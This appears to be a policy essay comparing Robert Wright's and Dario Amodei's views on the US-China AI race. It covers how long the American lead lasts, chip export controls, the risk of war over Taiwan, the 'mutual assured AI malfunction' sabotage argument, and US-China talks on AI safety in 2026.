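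Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No plausible lead is that long, so he expects such a slowdown would require an agreement with China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He is more willing than Wright to slow China down by other means if talks fail, but unlike Amodei, he would start with restraint rather than an advantage.

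Measuring a lead in months can be misleading. With a six-month lead, American companies could stop for six months, or work at half of China's pace for a year, before China caught up. If AI doubled the speed of Chinese research, they could stop for only three months. But Anthropic says that Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. If so, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and a one-month pause would shorten the lead by less than a month.

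Theft can also end a lead suddenly. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July. If a small company can do that, a government could probably steal an AI able to do research by itself, leaving no lead to use for safety work. Better security, which Amodei does ask for, would help his plan more directly than faster progress would, and it is one of the few measures that protect a lead without requiring anyone to race.

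America's advantage in chips is the better reason to think it can be cautious without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that advantage turns into more researchers and more experiments, so some slowing may set the United States back little or not at all overall. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage and estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would use up perhaps 1 or 2% of it. Parrack also considers what could undermine the advantage, such as China pooling its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or the chip controls failing.

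This helps both sides. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important thing the United States can control to keep China from closing the gap, and the size of the gap suggests that the controls have some value. But a country with nine times its rival's computing power has little excuse for refusing ordinary safety rules. Amodei has moved towards this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now answers "but China", a phrase Wright has complained about for years, partly by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

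### Whose competition?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies were further behind, by Anthropic's own estimate a few months later, so a longer American lead over China would hardly have spared Anthropic the choice between caution and speed.

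In the 2013 model, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the next team, whatever country that team is in. A San Francisco company a few weeks ahead of a local rival has little room to be careful, even if China is a year behind. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies, and he asks for that kind of coordination in his September plan. Such coordination needs the government's help, because companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law.

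Wright would say that fear of China keeps such a law from passing. Amodei partly agrees, since he told ChinaTalk in 2025 that opponents of AI legislation had been using the China argument. Anthropic hopes that a bigger lead will calm the fear. That might work, but American politicians have feared falling behind throughout a period when the United States was ahead, and companies that promote a lead as vital to national survival make it harder to vote for slowing down.

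### Would strength bring China to the table?

Anthropic says that useful talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. This makes some sense, since a country that is behind has more to gain from limits on the leader, and a leader with a comfortable margin can offer restraint without risking defeat. But the country that is behind also has to believe that the deal won't keep it there. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten to "throttle" China, then give up that threat in exchange for a deal in which both sides pace their AI development. His proposal keeps the pressure that Wright dislikes, but drops the lasting superiority that Amodei hoped for in 2024.

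Recent events fit either theory. Amodei said in early 2025 that, as he understood it, the Chinese had shown little interest when American officials came to talk about AI safety. By July 2026 the two governments had a formal dialogue on it, and in September they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. In between, Mythos had shown how capable American models were, as Anthropic's theory would require. But Trump had also eased the ban on chip sales and met Xi in Beijing, which is closer to what Wright recommends. The dialogue seems to deal mainly with the hacking dangers that Mythos made obvious, so shared fear of those dangers may have done more to bring the two governments together than either American strength or goodwill.

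Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, started from the hawks' premises and arrived at the idea of a treaty. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, which Wright published in July 2026, explains Harris's reasoning. The Trump administration had kept two new American models off the market for weeks while it assessed their dangers. One was Anthropic's Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Harris thought the caution was right in principle, because nobody knows how to stop people from getting around safeguards. He was certain that China would get around them and use the models for hacking. Perhaps the government should have waited longer. But if it routinely delays releases, American progress slows and China can use the time to get ahead.

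Harris sees only two ways out. One is a treaty that each side can verify and enforce, which he thinks would be "very hard" to achieve but will have to be considered. The other is to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI through what he calls "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war. Wright dislikes this second option for several reasons, including the difficulty of keeping such a conflict below the threshold. He is pleased that Harris can consider a treaty without trusting China or wishing it well, simply because he takes the dangers of AI seriously enough to want time for testing.

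Under the lead-first strategy, the United States can be careful without a treaty or sabotage if its lead is long enough to cover all the testing that new models need. Harris's choice also implies that he thinks the lead is too short, and the estimates above support him.

Some hawks who accept this would still keep the treaty separate from the rest of the relationship with China. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while remaining enemies, and these hawks think Washington could do the same with Beijing. Wright doubts that such "surgical collaboration" will be enough. A missile treaty could last for years because missiles changed slowly and each side could count them by satellite. AI changes within months, and an engineered virus or an escaped hacking program can start in either country and harm both. He expects the two governments will have to coordinate their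 policies in more and more detail, which would require far more economic and scientific contact than the hawks want.

Wright is probably right that one treaty wouldn't settle the matter, but a broad rapprochement could take a decade, and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. Wright doesn't insist that the rapprochement come first, though. He thinks if Washington and Beijing can keep even their narrow talks on hacking going, the talks will expand as the dangers grow.

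## Does seeking a lead make war more likely?

Most of Wright's case concerns what AI itself might do. But he also thinks the chip controls have made an ordinary war over Taiwan more likely, and he is exasperated that he has hardly ever heard anyone in the foreign policy establishment discuss this.

### The Taiwan argument

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and hasn't ruled out taking it by force, but an invasion would almost certainly stop the factories, as Wright explained on The Cognitive Revolution in 2024. If the United States were losing, it might bomb them as it retreated. If they survived, the Dutch company that makes their most advanced machines could in effect shut them down by withdrawing its support. Until October 2022, both China and the West could buy the best of these chips,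 so both stood to lose them in a war and had a reason to keep the peace. Wright compares this to mutually assured destruction, which kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other in the Cold War.

Because of the chip controls, China would lose much less if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. Wright imagines Chinese officials weighing an invasion every year. American weapons keep arriving in Taiwan, so an invasion isn't getting any easier, while China cares less and less about what happens to the factories. He isn't suggesting that Beijing would blow them up out of spite. The controls have also pushed China to build up its own chip industry, so after a war it might be better supplied than the West with the next grade of chips down, such as those in smartphones.

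Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 90 and expects to lose 100 by invading, including 20 from losing Taiwanese chips. It holds back, because invading would leave it 10 worse off. Without the chip loss, its expected losses fall to 80 and invading leaves it 10 better off, though neither the value of Taiwan nor the military balance has changed. If Beijing also thinks powerful AI is near, it has a second motive to invade, which is to cut off the American companies that depend on the same factories. If that is worth 15, the net gain rises to 25. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which somewhat weakens this second motive.

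Wright told Labenz that "you can't argue with the game theory", and he is right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain. In the example, the chip loss decides whether Beijing invades only because Beijing was already close to invading. If the other costs were 200 instead of 80, removing the chip loss would lower the total from 220 to 200, still far more than Taiwan is worth to Beijing. If an observer thinks the other costs are equally likely to be anything from 50 to 250, removing the chip loss raises the chance of an invasion from 10% to 20%. If the range is 80 to 480, the chance rises from zero to 2.5%.

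China probably has other strong reasons not to invade Taiwan. Wright himself mentions a "boatload of sanctions", a Chinese economy already in trouble and various diplomatic reasons to hesitate. China also still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and Labenz points out that it's hard to make a car, or much else, without them. When TSMC was founded in 1987, China had already gone almost four decades without invading. American naval power and the difficulty of crossing the strait deterred it more than chips did.

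People have debated for years whether chips protect Taiwan. The journalist Craig Addison called them a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Such a threat works best on a country that depends on the chips, so by their reasoning export controls that limit China's access to them would weaken the deterrent.

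The political scientist Dale Copeland offers more general support for Wright in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence on trade restrains a country while it expects the trade to continue, but can push it towards war once it expects to lose that trade. Japan depended heavily on American oil until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December. But Japan could replace the oil by seizing fields in the Dutch East Indies, while China couldn't expect to capture working chip factories. China's main gain on chips would therefore be to deny them to the United States.

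All this work came before the controls, so it can't measure their effect. The four years of peace since then don't settle the question either, because a small yearly risk of war could have doubled without one breaking out.

TSMC's machinery is so delicate that China could wreck it without conquering Taiwan. Labenz also reported Zvi Mowshowitz's view that China had left the factories alone because its leaders didn't yet believe, deep down, what many people in Silicon Valley believe, that AI was about to take off. This is reassuring only while they remain sceptical, and Wright thought they were just starting to take the idea seriously. By May 2026, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute was warning in print about rapid AI progress and loss of control. The factories are still standing, which suggests that the other consequences of an attack deter Beijing, or that it doubts a lead of some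 months would decide much.

### Attacking the data centres

China could also try to stop an American AI project directly. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Wright had Hendrycks on his podcast to discuss the paper and summarised it for his readers. The paper starts from the possibility that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, which could let one country dominate rivals only months behind it. A rival that foresaw this might sabotage the leader's data centres by hacking, or do something more violent. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that awareness of this danger could keep the peace, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction",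 or MAIM.

How tempting an attack looks depends on how bad it would be to come second. Suppose Beijing values rough equality at 50 and American dominance at 10, and would lose 25 to retaliation and other damage if it attempted sabotage. If it does nothing, it ends up with 10. If it attacks, it ends up with 25 if the attack succeeds and −15 if it fails. Attacking is the better choice when the chance of success is above five in eight. But if second place were worth 40, even a certain success would gain Beijing only 10 and lose it 25, so it wouldn't attack. A defender of the entente could say that sharing AI's benefits is meant to make second place more attractive, provided Beijing trusted the offer.

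The MAIM paper favours the chip controls, but it supports Wright on one important point by accepting that a country facing domination might attack. By that reasoning, a lead becomes more dangerous as it becomes more decisive, and therefore as the lead-first strategy gets closer to success. Wright adds that the Taiwanese factories could then become a target. In the war game that Labenz played, the United States and China went to war even though the AI systems were fairly benign.

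Wright doubts that MAIM would keep the peace. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but governments could easily disagree about which training run or trade restriction amounts to a bid for dominance. MAIM works only if each government can tell when it is frightening the other, and he thinks the United States has been very bad at that.

But parts of the MAIM argument weaken Wright's case. If this kind of deterrence worked, the two countries could avoid the worst outcome without the trust he wants to build. Sabotage is also a far smaller undertaking than invading Taiwan, so a frightened Beijing would probably try it first, and sabotage doesn't necessarily lead straight to war. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. No war followed at the time, although Iran was much weaker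 than its opponents.

The fear of domination also doesn't depend on chip controls. An American company might pull far ahead even if China could buy every chip it wanted, and China would then have the same reason to attack. Inspections or agreed limits on AI development might remove that reason. MAIM is therefore a better argument for the agreement Wright wants than for his view that the chip controls are the main problem.

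### What the chip controls have done

American companies still can't sell China their most advanced AI chips. The best chip China may buy, under licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says few orders have come in (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the ban by renting chips in other countries. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing requirements. Congress is considering more bills, including one to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits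 on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

The new rule matters for Wright's argument because Nvidia's chips in Malaysia also come from TSMC. Washington is closing this route, which leaves China with a little less to lose in a war over Taiwan. The H200 licences could partly reverse this, but only if Chinese companies use them.

The controls seem to have made it harder for Chinese companies to train the most advanced models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Bessent said in November 2026 that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". He has a policy to defend, but Chinese state media partly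 agree. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who think tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power, and a CNBC report that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could widen through 2027.

It's harder to tell how much the controls sped up China's chipmaking, because Beijing wanted its own industry long before 2022 and set up a large state fund for chip companies in 2014. But the controls probably strengthened that effort, because Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's products and now had a reason to buy Chinese ones. The lack of H200 orders suggests that this shift can continue even when Washington relaxes a restriction. Chip controls were also missing from the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks*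 (2026) attributes this partly to China feeling less need for relief as it became more self-sufficient.

If China made its own advanced chips, it would lose less in a war that destroyed TSMC's factories, but it would also have less reason to start a war, since a country that expects to catch up can wait. The most dangerous combination would be a China that couldn't get Taiwanese chips and had given up hope of replacing them. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, the export controls have done what their supporters wanted, but they have also brought China closer to that situation.

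### How China has responded

Beijing answered Amodei's September essay two days after he published it. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Three days before the essay appeared, the commerce ministry had accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry was answering American complaints about distillation. It threatened countermeasures but also offered talks on AI. Beijing objects mainly to American policy, and would do so even if Amodei had never written about China.

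Amodei's way of framing the competition may matter more to Chinese researchers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in September. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also wrote that he had no choice but to join the race, because other companies would build the same technology if he stopped. Amodei reasons in much the same way about China.

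Online comments on the post were mostly supportive. Zhang says Chinese technologists used to think they shared hopes and business interests with their American counterparts, but are now discovering that some Americans think they are fighting a new Cold War. One popular post and its readers can't represent a whole profession, and Liu's complaint is also partly about closed models and concentrated power, which worry people in many countries. Still, Wright would expect this kind of reaction. Zhang finds a different misunderstanding among political analysts in Beijing. They look for profit motives or a coordinated plot and often miss how sincerely Americans like Amodei believe what they say, so they too show little of the cognitive empathy that Wright wants from Washington.

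Meanwhile, the two governments have been talking more. The AI dialogue they agreed on in May is their first since 2024. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on the channel for AI incidents and on speeding up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control. Xi also warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could cause "major setbacks" in relations.

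There is little sign that pressure produced this cooperation. If China had agreed to talk in order to escape the chip controls, it would presumably have emphasized them more in May. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators believe Washington was the side under pressure and wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The Chinese institute that warned about rapid AI progress did point to Mythos, as Anthropic's theory would predict, but it presented AI risk as a problem for both countries to manage.

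The record looks more like cooperation despite the rivalry. The two governments agreed on the incident channel two weeks after Amodei's essay, and the chip rule didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting. This is some evidence against Wright's expectation that the chip war will poison relations. But Trump seems to think the controls can do damage. When officials argued over why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, he suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, relations stayed calm partly because the US held back on controls.

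The agreements so far are also easy ones, since neither country has to slow down or reveal much about its AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wants similarly limited work on clearly shared risks, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing. This is close to the "surgical collaboration" Wright thinks won't be enough. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is closer to Wright's view, saying that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She adds that China won't submit to safety rules the United States has written alone.

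Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on the most advanced AI would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the computing power needed for it. The two countries could set up a hotline without settling that question, but they would have to settle it to agree on limits to AI development. Both would also need engineers like Liu to explain their systems to people they have learned to distrust.
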